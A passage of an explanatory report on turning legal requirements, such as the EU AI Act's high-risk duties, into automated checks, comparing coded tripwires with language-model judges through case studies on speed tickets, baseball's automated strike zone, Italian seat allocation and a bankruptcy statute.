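# Turning legal requirements into automated checks for AI systems: fixed rules and model-based judges

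## Rules, standards and the two kinds of automated check

Legislators, regulators and companies write requirements for AI systems in prose. Software can enforce a requirement only after someone has turned it into a check, a procedure that takes facts about a system or its conduct and returns a verdict. Some checks are fixed rules in code. Others use a language model to judge from the evidence whether the conduct meets the requirement. Two duties in the European Union's AI Act show why both kinds exist.

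Article 19 of the AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the company that develops it) to keep the system's automatic logs for "at least six months". A few lines of code can check this from the dates when each log was created and deleted. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. A simple calculation can't establish this, because a system may have a stop button that nobody on the shift has the authority to press, and a reviewer who approves every recommendation unread leaves much the same record as one who reads them all and agrees.

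### The AI Act and its high-risk requirements

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring. The next level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet a list of requirements. The other two levels carry lighter duties or none.

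Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life so that the remaining risk can be judged "acceptable" (Article 9). They must use training and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" (Article 10), write technical documentation before the system goes on the market (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12). Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must get instructions that let them interpret its output (Article 13). The system must also allow human oversight (Article 14) and have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Under Article 8, how these requirements apply depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The articles contain few numbers. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy but requires the provider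 to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand, but doesn't specify them beyond requiring that they suit the system's purpose.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

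The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out by then. One would expect the standards to provide tests and figures for words like "appropriate". Until they exist, anyone who writes a check for Articles 8 to 15 has to choose the figures without them.

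### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the six-month minimum a rule and effective oversight a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when they get their content: lawmakers define a rule before anyone acts, while a court or regulator works out what a standard requires afterwards, when assessing what somebody did. The Act's threshold for the computing power used to train general-purpose models is also a rule. Words such as "reasonable" and "fair" usually mark a standard.

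The timing determines who bears the cost. A rule costs more to make than a standard, because someone has to investigate the problem and settle the answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each person has to predict what an adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator then has to work it out. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules. So a rule tends to be worth its cost where the same situation comes up often. If ten thousand firms dispose of the same solvent, one investigation can serve them all. For a chemical that two laboratories use once a year, it may be cheaper to forbid "dangerous" disposal and let an adjudicator decide what that means if a case arises.

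Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how finely a law sorts behaviour from when somebody supplies that detail, though people often confuse the two. A tax code is made of rules and is very complex, while a judge who applies a standard may weigh twenty factors or only one. The distinction matters for automation because a program can work through four hundred nested exceptions as reliably as one, but it cannot apply content that nobody has supplied. A programmer who codes "effective oversight" as "a human approved the output" has made a rule where the legislature chose not to, without the legislature's authority.

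Real provisions mix rules and standards, which makes requirements hard to sort. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. A program can count the confirmations, but deciding whether those people have the "necessary competence" takes judgement.

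### Open texture, over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Rules leave doubtful cases too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" alone cannot settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart contrasted a word's core of settled meaning with a penumbra of debatable cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of legal language "open texture".

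Hart thought that better drafting could not remove all uncertainty about how a rule applies. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they haven't pictured. A council that bans vehicles from a park for peace and quiet has not yet considered how much quiet it would give up to allow a child's electric car.

Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), also challenged the idea of a core of settled meaning. In his example, veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is hard to see why a ban on traffic should apply to it. The meaning of "vehicle" is clear enough here, but the rule's wording conflicts with its purpose.

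A programmer who codes the park rule might define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The check would be over-inclusive, because it would stop ambulances and electric wheelchairs, which the law was not meant to keep out. It would also be under-inclusive, because it would allow a horse-drawn cart or a pack of racing cyclists, which the law was meant to cover. Changing the definition can correct one error but introduce another. For example, exempting anything under 200 kilograms would allow the wheelchair but also a moped.

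The reason is that any fixed rule picks out cases by a closed list of features, here wheels, motor and weight, while its purpose, here quiet and safety, can depend on features nobody thought to list. Rule and purpose agree in every case only if the drafters foresaw every feature that would matter and gave each the right importance, which they will not have done for a broad purpose in a changing world. Kaplow rightly notes that people who blame rules for this often compare a simple rule with a standard that a judge applies in full detail. A more complex rule takes more work and narrows the gap, but it does not help with cases that nobody foresaw.

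Like other fixed rules, the six-month minimum for keeping logs fits some cases badly. It may be longer than a trivial system needs, and it may be too short for a recruitment tool if a rejected applicant learns in the ninth month that there are grounds for a complaint. Article 19 addresses the second risk by also requiring that logs be kept for an "appropriate" period, and a check that tests only the six-month minimum misses this requirement.

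### Deterministic tripwires

A deterministic tripwire is a fixed, coded check over stated facts. It always gives the same answer for the same input, and it triggers a block, an alert or a duty. Before the check can run, a person or system must state the facts in a form that code can read, such as a date, an amount or a yes-or-no field.

A tripwire for the six-month floor, for example, runs whenever a program requests the deletion of a log. It reads the log's date, today's date, and two fields that record whether the provider controls the log and whether another law, such as data-protection law, sets a different period. The code uses these to evaluate three predicates, which are conditions that can be true or false of the case. It refuses the deletion if the provider controls the log, fewer than six months have passed, and no other law sets a different period. After a refusal, it records the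 request, the facts and the outcome, and may alert a compliance officer.

Even this small program contains legal decisions. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, depending on the starting date, so a programmer who writes "180 days" lets the system delete every log too early. Whether another law sets a different period is a legal conclusion that a person has to reach before filling in the field. If that person is wrong, the check will repeat the error every time. The code also cannot detect a log that the system never wrote.

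The provider can also choose when the check runs. A check before release can reject any version of the system whose storage settings erase logs after 90 days. A check at each action can stop a particular deletion. A check that runs afterwards, such as a nightly scan, can find that logs are missing but cannot restore them. Earlier checks prevent more violations, but their mistakes also do more harm because a wrongful block takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

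Programmers have been writing law in this form for about forty years. Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the United Kingdom's 1981 nationality statute into rules of the form "this conclusion holds if these conditions hold". For example, a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect to a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. The program worked backwards from a question about citizenship to the conditions that would answer it, and asked the user for any missing facts. The user also had to decide whether terms such as "good character" applied, because they had no definition to translate. The later Rules as Code movement took the idea into government. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, finds no settled agreement on what the movement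 is, and arranges its projects along a spectrum. At the mild end, drafters label statutes to make them easier to search, or use software to look for contradictions in a bill. Special programming languages for legislation, such as Catala, are further along. At the far end, a legislature would enact the code itself as law, and computers would enforce it.

Diver is wary of that far end. A rule in natural language takes effect through people, who interpret it in context and can contest the interpretation, whereas self-executing code acts before anyone interprets the rule. This objection applies more strongly to a tripwire that blocks an action than to one that sends an alert. Whoever reads an alert can still interpret the rule, but a block has already applied the programmer's interpretation, and a person who disagrees can only appeal afterwards.

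### Model-based judges

The nationality program left the question of "good character" to its user. A model-based judge instead gives such questions to a language model, which receives a requirement and some evidence and decides whether the evidence meets the requirement.

To check a human oversight requirement, someone might first break it into narrower questions. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, helps because it lists what the system must enable its overseers to do: understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, override it, and halt the system. Someone then gathers the evidence, perhaps the user manual, a description of the interface, training materials and six months of override records. The model receives this evidence with its instructions and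 returns an answer to each question, usually with a score and written reasons. Ordinary code turns the answers into a consequence: the system passes, the release stops, or the case is escalated to a more expensive model or a human.

A judge can run at the same points as a tripwire. It can check test conversations before release. Running it at each action adds the delay and expense of another model call, so operators may prefer to keep it for risky actions. It can also check all the logs, or a sample of them, afterwards.

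Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes a working system of this type, named govllm, which scores the answers of language models against criteria from the AI Act, data-protection law and other sources. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. The judge gives each criterion a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the weighted sum

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

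Each criterion also has a minimum, and a model that falls below any minimum receives no more traffic, whatever its total. Suppose that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The total is 0.805, but if the minimum for the third criterion is 0.5, the model is still excluded. Without the minimum, good transparency could make up for poor data protection, which is not how legal duties work. The minimum is itself a deterministic tripwire, applied to a judge's score instead of a date. The design also sends a case to a human when several judges disagree by more than a set amount, on the theory that disagreement indicates a legal grey zone. Dussert has not yet tested that part of the design.

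The judges did poorly. Dussert had four small models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, answer checklists of yes-or-no questions about 49 annotated exchanges, and compared their answers with the annotations. Agreement ranged from 51.5% to 69.1% across the models, while random guessing would get about 50%. Changing the order of the questions cut agreement by up to 25 percentage points for some judges, although the order has no bearing on whether an answer complies with the law. These models ran on a laptop and are far weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a strong judge can do. The sensitivity to order is more instructive, because a tripwire cannot make that kind of error. Operators can configure a model to repeat its answer when the input is identical, but it may still answer differently when the same facts are reordered or reworded.

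Dussert reviews other known biases of model judges, which tend to prefer longer answers, defer to apparent authority and favour text from their own model family. The last bias is awkward for a company that uses one of its models to check another.

### Measuring how well a check works

To measure a check's accuracy, an evaluator needs cases with known right answers, usually labels from lawyers or other experts. A false positive is a flag on conduct that complied, and a false negative is a violation that the check missed. Precision is the share of flags that were correct. Recall is the share of real violations that the check flagged.

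Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are violations, and that a check flags 80 cases, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/80, or 50%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 cases correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. A check that never flags anything has the same accuracy, so accuracy alone is almost useless for judging a check when violations are rare. Whether to favor precision or recall depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag blocks somebody's work, precision matters more, because each false alarm stops legitimate work. If a flag only sends the case to a reviewer, many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for higher recall.

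False positives correspond to over-inclusion, and false negatives to under-inclusion, only if experts labelled the test cases according to the law's purpose. If they labelled them by the text of the rule, the figures measure how faithfully the code follows the text. A check enforcing a ban on vehicles in a park could then score perfectly and still turn away every ambulance. Labels based on purpose would expose that error, but experts agree less readily about a law's purpose than about its text.

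Calibration also matters for judges that report how confident they are. A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Escalation often depends on calibration. Suppose an operator sends a case to a human only when the judge's confidence is below 80%. If only 70% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct, the other 30% are wrong and no human sees them.

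Often nobody has an agreed right answer, and researchers measure instead how far two assessors agree with each other, whether both are models, both are lawyers, or one of each. Raw agreement flatters them, since two assessors who pass nearly everything will agree on most cases whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

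κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges each assess the same 100 cases, pass 70 apiece and agree on 80. By chance, both would pass a case with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. If each judge instead passes 90 cases and they still agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Each judge then fails ten cases, but they never fail the same one. Kappa does not show whether the judges are right. Two copies of one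 model with the same blind spot can reach a kappa of 1 and miss the same violations.

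## Clear rules turned into code: a speed limit, a strike zone and an electoral law

A speed limit seems easy to automate because legislators have already chosen the number, a sensor can measure the car's speed, and a program only has to compare the two. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether programmers who worked separately on the same limits and the same journey would all issue the same tickets. Hartzog was a law professor, and the other three taught at the US Military Academy at West Point.

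### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

The researchers had 52 programmers each write a program to issue mock speeding tickets from the record of one car's commute. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled the matching speed limits by hand.

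The researchers divided the programmers into three groups. One had to enforce the letter of the law, which meant ticketing every violation, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Another had to enforce the law's intent and tolerate minor infractions. The third worked from a written specification, which the researchers also explained aloud. A computer scientist and an attorney had checked the specification for accuracy.

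The drive lasted 66 minutes. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, gives results for two of the groups. The letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets, and the intent group issued one. These figures are presumably averages, since every programmer wrote a separate program. Individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*.

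The gap between 498 and one arose partly because the researchers gave the two groups different instructions. But even the seemingly complete instruction to "ticket every violation" left the programmers to decide what counted as one violation, how much speeding to tolerate and how to use a sensor that takes readings continuously.

Changing the tolerance alone could produce almost any number of tickets. Because the driver was never more than 10 mph over the limit, a program that allowed a 10 mph margin would have issued none. The posted limit doesn't specify a margin, but there are good reasons to allow some. Sensors make errors, and on hills this car went over the limit even with its cruise control set at the limit. Ars Technica adds that most police officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket.

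The sampling rate matters because an officer with a speed gun typically takes one reading, while an on-board computer can take thousands. Suppose a car stays above the limit for five minutes. A program that reads the speed once a second and treats every reading as an offence issues 300 tickets. For the same driving, it issues 3,000 at ten readings a second and five at one reading a minute. The letter group's total equals one ticket every eight seconds, which suggests that many of its programs counted readings roughly this way.

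A programmer can avoid that by treating consecutive readings above the limit as a single offence, which turns the 300 tickets into one. But the program then needs a rule for when an offence ends. If a driver in a 55 mph zone wavers between 54 and 56, a program that ends the offence at the first reading below the limit will issue a new ticket each time the speed goes back above it, and a faster sensor will detect more of these crossings. Another program might wait until the driver has stayed below the limit for thirty seconds. Programmers also had to decide whether ten minutes of speeding is a worse offence than ten seconds. Police officers rarely face these questions, because pulling a car over ends the episode and they usually write one ticket for it.

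A posted speed limit determines whether a car was above the limit at a given moment, but not what counts as one punishable offence. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, use "computational law" to mean a law that its makers intend software to enforce. They observe that when such a law is written in ordinary language, the coder has to choose among several interpretations.

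Shay and her co-authors recommended that legislatures or police forces write a software specification and test the resulting programs rigorously. A specification still involves the same choices about margins and counting, but one accountable body makes them, in a text that lawyers and drivers can read before anyone gets a ticket. The programmers in this experiment were students without legal training working on a single drive, so professionals might well agree more often. However, mixed teams of lawyers and programmers also make errors.

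### Baseball's automated strike zone

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional baseball league in North America, had more time and money for a similar problem, and it controlled the rule. A pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher. If the batter does not swing, the umpire calls a "strike" when the ball passes through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate, and a "ball" when it misses. MLB began testing its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) in 2019 but did not adopt it for every regular-season game until 2026. The system now tracks pitches with twelve high-speed cameras.

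In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied those seven years through documents, visits to games and umpire camps, and interviews with seven MLB executives and eleven fans. They found that the system does not enforce the zone in the rulebook.

| | Rulebook zone | Zone that ABS enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, in the batting stance | 53.5% of the batter's standing height |
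| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | A three-dimensional box over home plate | A flat plane at the midpoint of the plate |

For a batter six feet tall, the ABS zone runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. If that batter crouches, the rulebook zone shrinks, but the ABS zone stays the same.

In 2023 MLB tested a strike zone based on the batter's stance. The cameras had no point to measure between the hip joint and the shoulder, so MLB set the top of the zone eight inches above the midpoint of the hips. It went back to standing height because of worries about reliability. Height is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the rule is about, and its practical advantage is that it doesn't change from pitch to pitch.

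MLB also took several attempts to settle the percentages. It tested tops of the zone from 51% to 56% of the batter's height, a range of 3.6 inches for the six-foot batter. No principle in the rulebook favours one figure over another, and MLB chose the numbers for their effect on the game. It wanted more balls in play, because fans like action, so it hoped to reduce both strikeouts and walks. When it shrank the zone, strikeouts fell but walks rose. The final zone is slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling, and strikeouts fell slightly in testing.

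The shape of the strike zone caused more trouble. In 2019 the system enforced a three-dimensional box, as the rulebook requires, and players complained. A curveball drops steeply as it crosses the plate, so it can clip the bottom of the box at the front and be below it by the middle. Under the rulebook that is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. MLB replaced the box with a flat plane and moved it from the front of the plate towards the middle, after asking umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. Umpires warned that if they called such pitches strikes, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". Players found the version closest to the rulebook strangest because they had learned the game from umpires' calls.

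MLB also had to decide how often to use the system. Under full automation, ABS calls every pitch and relays the call to the umpire's earpiece. In the challenge format, the umpire calls every pitch and a team may appeal to ABS until two of its appeals have failed. In a 2024 MLB survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% wanted umpires to make every call, and 8% wanted full automation. The 8% understates their acceptance of ABS, since 62% chose a format in which it can overrule a human. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% preferred umpires and 23% preferred full automation. One objection to full automation is that it would make "framing" worthless. Catchers frame a borderline pitch by moving subtly to make it look like a strike, a skill that many in baseball value as an art.

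### Does the technology become the rule?

Wang and colleagues conclude that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is". They argue that evaluators should study how people experience a system, not only how far it departs from the written rule. They point out that the rulebook strike zone never governed play by itself, because the same rulebook made the umpire's judgement final. They extend the argument to speed cameras, many of which fine only drivers several miles per hour over the posted limit. Engineers want a margin for measurement error, and the public would not accept fines for going one mile per hour over when officers don't issue them.

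This claim describes well what people subject to a system have to plan for. A pitcher who wants to win a challenge should aim at the flat plane, since nobody can appeal from ABS to the rulebook. But the claim doesn't account well for mistakes. League officials put the tracking system's median error at 0.17 inches and were 99% confident that the system was within 0.48 inches. Suppose a pitch misses the plane by a quarter of an inch and the system shows it touching. If the output were the rule, the call would be right by definition, and there would be no error for MLB to measure.

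In *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that a scorer whose rulings are final can still get one wrong, because there is a scoring rule that the scorer is supposed to apply. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, people would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Like the scorer in the ordinary game, ABS makes final calls but can still fail to meet its specification.

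People's experience also doesn't reliably reveal such failures. After a challenge, the stadium shows an animation of about ten seconds that ends with a close-up of the ball at the edge of the zone. One fan told the researchers that the animation could show "a single seam clip the zone", and estimated that the system was 99% accurate. The animation would look just as convincing if the measurement were a quarter of an inch off. Surveys and interviews can show whether players accept a zone, which matters a great deal in a sport, but checking whether the cameras locate it accurately requires measurement.

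The argument is weaker still for public law. MLB writes the rulebook and runs the system, so it can change either to match the other. A company that codes the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as 180 days has not changed the legal minimum, even if everyone is satisfied with the software. Likewise, a driver can contest a ticket from a badly calibrated camera, because the camera does not set the speed limit. An evaluator therefore has to compare a legal check's output with the coded specification, and then the specification with the law. The ABS zone does well on the first comparison, but its specification departs from the rulebook by design.

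Even in baseball, the system decides few calls. In 2024, teams in Triple-A, the highest minor league, made an average of 3.9 challenges a game, on roughly 1% of pitches. Umpires decided the rest, although they have reason to learn the ABS zone because the system can overturn their calls.

### One election, several sets of deputies

The ABS engineers had to replace features that their cameras could not measure, whereas electoral law requires only vote counts and arithmetic. Even so, *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) shows that the same votes can elect different people under Italy's electoral law. The law first fixes how many proportional seats each party or coalition wins nationally, then distributes those seats among 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, a party gets one seat for each full quota of votes. Leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remaining fractions,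 except those that have already reached their national total. The law does not specify how to coordinate this exception across constituencies. If officials complete one constituency at a time, a party may reach its total early and lose its claim to leftover seats in later constituencies.

Crafa had earlier identified three possible algorithms in the text of the law, and Coppola ran all three on the votes from the 2022 election to the Chamber of Deputies. The algorithm that officials apply in practice gives the same result in any order, barring ties, and Coppola's program matched the official winners by name in 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. The one-at-a-time algorithm replaced four deputies with four others when run in the order of the official worksheets, and six when that order was reversed. Across 1,000 random orders, it produced 560 different outcomes, and in 29% of those orders it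 left one or two seats that no rule in the text could fill. The third algorithm left two seats unfilled even in the official order.

In the procedures that officials have documented, each party's national total stays the same, so the choice affects only which people enter parliament and from which territory. In a further 9% of the random orders, the party totals also changed. Coppola calls the three readings admissible as algorithms, which is a weaker claim than saying a court would accept them. The 560 outcomes therefore measure how much the text leaves to whoever implements it, and do not put the 2022 result in legal doubt. The disputed passage contains no vague words, so a lawyer searching for them would have missed the gap, which lies in the order of the steps. Running the code on real votes in several orders exposed it.

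### Full enforcement and discretion

A programmer could resolve all these ambiguities and still produce a system that the legislators would not have wanted. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that many laws assume, without stating it, that enforcement will involve leniency and discretion. Legislators wrote them for police forces that would miss most violations and choose to ignore some of the rest. Software that catches every violation breaks that assumption, even if it follows the wording of the law.

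The assumption can affect the number in the rule. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a Maryland interstate with a posted limit of 55 mph, where anyone driving that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He suggests the phrase "optimal hypocrisy" for strict laws with limited enforcement. If legislators chose 55 expecting traffic to move at 65, a camera that fines drivers at 56 enforces a stricter limit than they intended.

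The appropriate penalty also depends on how often the law is enforced. Suppose the fine is $150 and police catch one speeding trip in 500. Speeding then costs a driver an average of 30 cents a trip. If cameras catch every trip, it costs $150, and a legislature that set the fine high because few speeders would be caught has little reason to keep it there. If the system issues a ticket for every reading, the total becomes absurd. At $150 each, the letter group's 498 tickets for one commute would come to $74,700. The students seem to have seen the problem, since they overwhelmingly said no when asked whether they would want the systems they had designed to monitor their own driving.

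An officer would excuse some speeding drivers, such as one rushing an injured child to hospital. A programmer has to anticipate the explanations that an officer can hear at the roadside. The Oxford Uehiro Centre distinguishes this problem from factual error, since a program that measures the speed correctly may still be inadequate because some discretion would be better. Speeding is a strict liability offence, meaning that the prosecution need not prove intent, and the Centre wonders whether legislators enact such offences partly in the hope that police will not catch everyone.

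Hartzog and colleagues also argue that a system that made violations impossible would prevent people from changing unjust laws by breaking them, as they have sometimes done. This matters more for laws on protest than for speed limits. For both, they divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and recommend that anyone who automates one of these keep human judgement and delay in the others. A camera could detect speeding, for example, while an officer decides whether to issue a ticket. They expect pressure against this arrangement, because easy detection produces more cases than officers can read. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* treats speed cameras as an early form of a much wider system, in which AI tells people how to comply with the law in any situation and records when they do not.

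One argument for consistent enforcement is that police officers use their discretion unevenly. In Florida, the cost of a speeding ticket jumps at 10 mph over the limit, and officers often write 9 mph on the ticket to spare the driver the higher fine. Officers therefore record far more tickets at exactly 9 mph over than drivers' real speeds could explain. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2018) used this excess to measure leniency in the Florida Highway Patrol and found that officers gave minority drivers the discount less often. About 35% of white drivers got the discount, compared with 25% of Black and Hispanic drivers, according to Mother Jones' *New Study Says Florida Traffic Cops Are Biased* (2017).

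The discount also depended on which officer stopped the car. Goncalves and Mello attributed the whole racial disparity to about 40% of officers. A third of officers showed no leniency to anyone, writing fewer than 1% of their tickets at 9 mph over, according to a summary of the research in Econofact. A program that gave every driver the same margin would remove both the racial disparity and the variation between officers. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias and abuse of discretion, and that more certain punishment should, in theory, reduce offending.

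Even when cameras treat all drivers identically, the fines may not burden them equally. Rankin, Moses and Powers (2024) argue in *Automated Stategraft* that US cities use automated traffic fines to close budget gaps and that Black communities increasingly bear the cost. They describe a young Chicago entrepreneur who received eleven tickets within a year for driving only slightly too fast. City officials still decide where to put the cameras and at what speed they trigger. That discretion is at least easier to examine than an officer's, because anyone with a list of sites and thresholds can check it, whereas exposing the Florida pattern took a statistical analysis of the patrol's tickets.

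A legislature can therefore make full enforcement much less harsh by changing the rule itself. It can publish a tolerance, define a continuous stretch of speeding as one offence and lower the fine to account for near-certain detection. Drivers will soon treat the tolerance as the real limit, so it has to be a speed the legislature can accept. The driver with the injured child still needs a person to appeal to, and that person may be more sympathetic to some drivers than to others. If reviewers see only contested tickets and must record their reasons, fewer decisions depend on their sympathy, and an auditor can check those decisions for the kind of disparity found in Florida.

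## Lawyers and programmers encode a bankruptcy statute

The programmers in the speed-limit experiment worked without a lawyer. People who write about legal software often recommend including one and starting with laws whose meaning is settled. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested both recommendations in *Code-ifying the Law*. They gave fifteen small teams the same excerpt from US bankruptcy law and asked each team to build a web tool that would advise people on how the excerpt applied to them.

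### Three kinds of debt and one open term

In a personal bankruptcy, a US court can discharge many of a person's debts, which means the person no longer has to pay them. The excerpt, from section 523(a) of title 11 of the United States Code, lists debts that the person must still pay. One provision covers debts for embezzlement, larceny, and fraud by someone entrusted with other people's money. Another covers domestic support, such as alimony and child support. A third covers education debts, mainly student loans, unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

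Courts agree on how the three provisions fit together. They assess each debt separately, so for any debt *d*:

*d* survives if fraud(*d*) or support(*d*) or (education(*d*) and not hardship)

This part of the statute is a rule that applies to each debt separately. If a debtor owes medical bills, child support and a student loan, bankruptcy cancels the medical bills but not the child support, and it cancels the student loan only if repaying it would cause hardship.

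"Undue hardship" is a standard, and courts disagree about how to apply it. Most federal appeals courts use the Brunner test, named after a 1987 case, which requires debtors to prove that they could not keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loans, that this situation is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two federal circuits use a more lenient test that considers the totality of the circumstances, including the debtor's resources, reasonable expenses and anything else relevant. Most judges have to follow their region's test, but they still decide whether a particular debtor meets it.

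### What the fifteen teams built

The 25 participants were 19 computer scientists, all students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and six law students who had done professional legal work. Five of the computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. They took part remotely in 2021, had up to five hours and could use the internet. The researchers supplied a skeleton website and recorded screens and conversations. They also saved a copy of the code every thirty seconds, and afterwards tested each tool on imaginary debtors with different combinations of debts.

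| | Programmer-only teams (9) | Mixed teams (6) |
|---|---|---|
| **The three kinds of debt** | | |
| Correct, separate advice on each | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or incomplete advice | 8 | 5 |
| **"Undue hardship"** | | |
| Left the user to interpret the phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from another area of law | 2 | 0 |
| Left hardship out, so that all education debt survives | 1 | 0 |
| Replaced it with a stricter test | 0 | 5 |
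| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Thirteen teams failed on the part of the statute that courts regard as settled. Several programmer-only teams thought that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this "doesn't seem right" but trusted their reading of the text. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Their tools showed no more questions once a user reported child support, so a user who also had student loans would never learn about the hardship exception.

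Most of these programmers considered the task simple. The computer scientists spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. The one programmer-only team that got the structure right did so because its partners disagreed. One believed that the three provisions depended on each other. The other looked up the citation, found an explanation from the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit, and persuaded the first that they did not.

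No programmer-only team noticed that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six teams asked users whether the term applied to them. The 1986 nationality program also left "good character" to its user, but a debtor would use this tool to find out what counts as undue hardship and could not be expected to know the answer. In three of those six teams, someone had found the Brunner test while searching, but the team still left it out. Two other teams searched for the phrase and copied a definition from the Americans with Disabilities Act, although their sources were about employers, not debtors.

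All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity, and five removed it by making the test harsher. Three used only Brunner, which one law student preferred because it was "much more specific" than the alternative. Many of the law students also replaced the "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, then roughly $30,000 for a household of four. The poverty line is easy to code, but courts have discharged the loans of many people above it. A family of four with an income of $34,000 and high medical costs might persuade a judge but would fail the check. The other two teams merged the two judicial tests, which no court does, and made the wording more rigid. One of their tools asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", whereas judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet.

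All five teams chose proxies for hardship that erred against the debtor, though a proxy could just as easily have been too generous. Escher and colleagues suggest that translating law into code may make it harsher in general, but they leave the question to future research, and five teams working on one phrase cannot settle it. The recordings suggest that the teams erred this way because the law students believed software needs sharp categories, and the sharpest available reading of this phrase was also the strictest. The same result seems likely wherever a law offers relief in vague terms and its narrowest reading is the easiest to code.

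### From the lawyer's reading to the code

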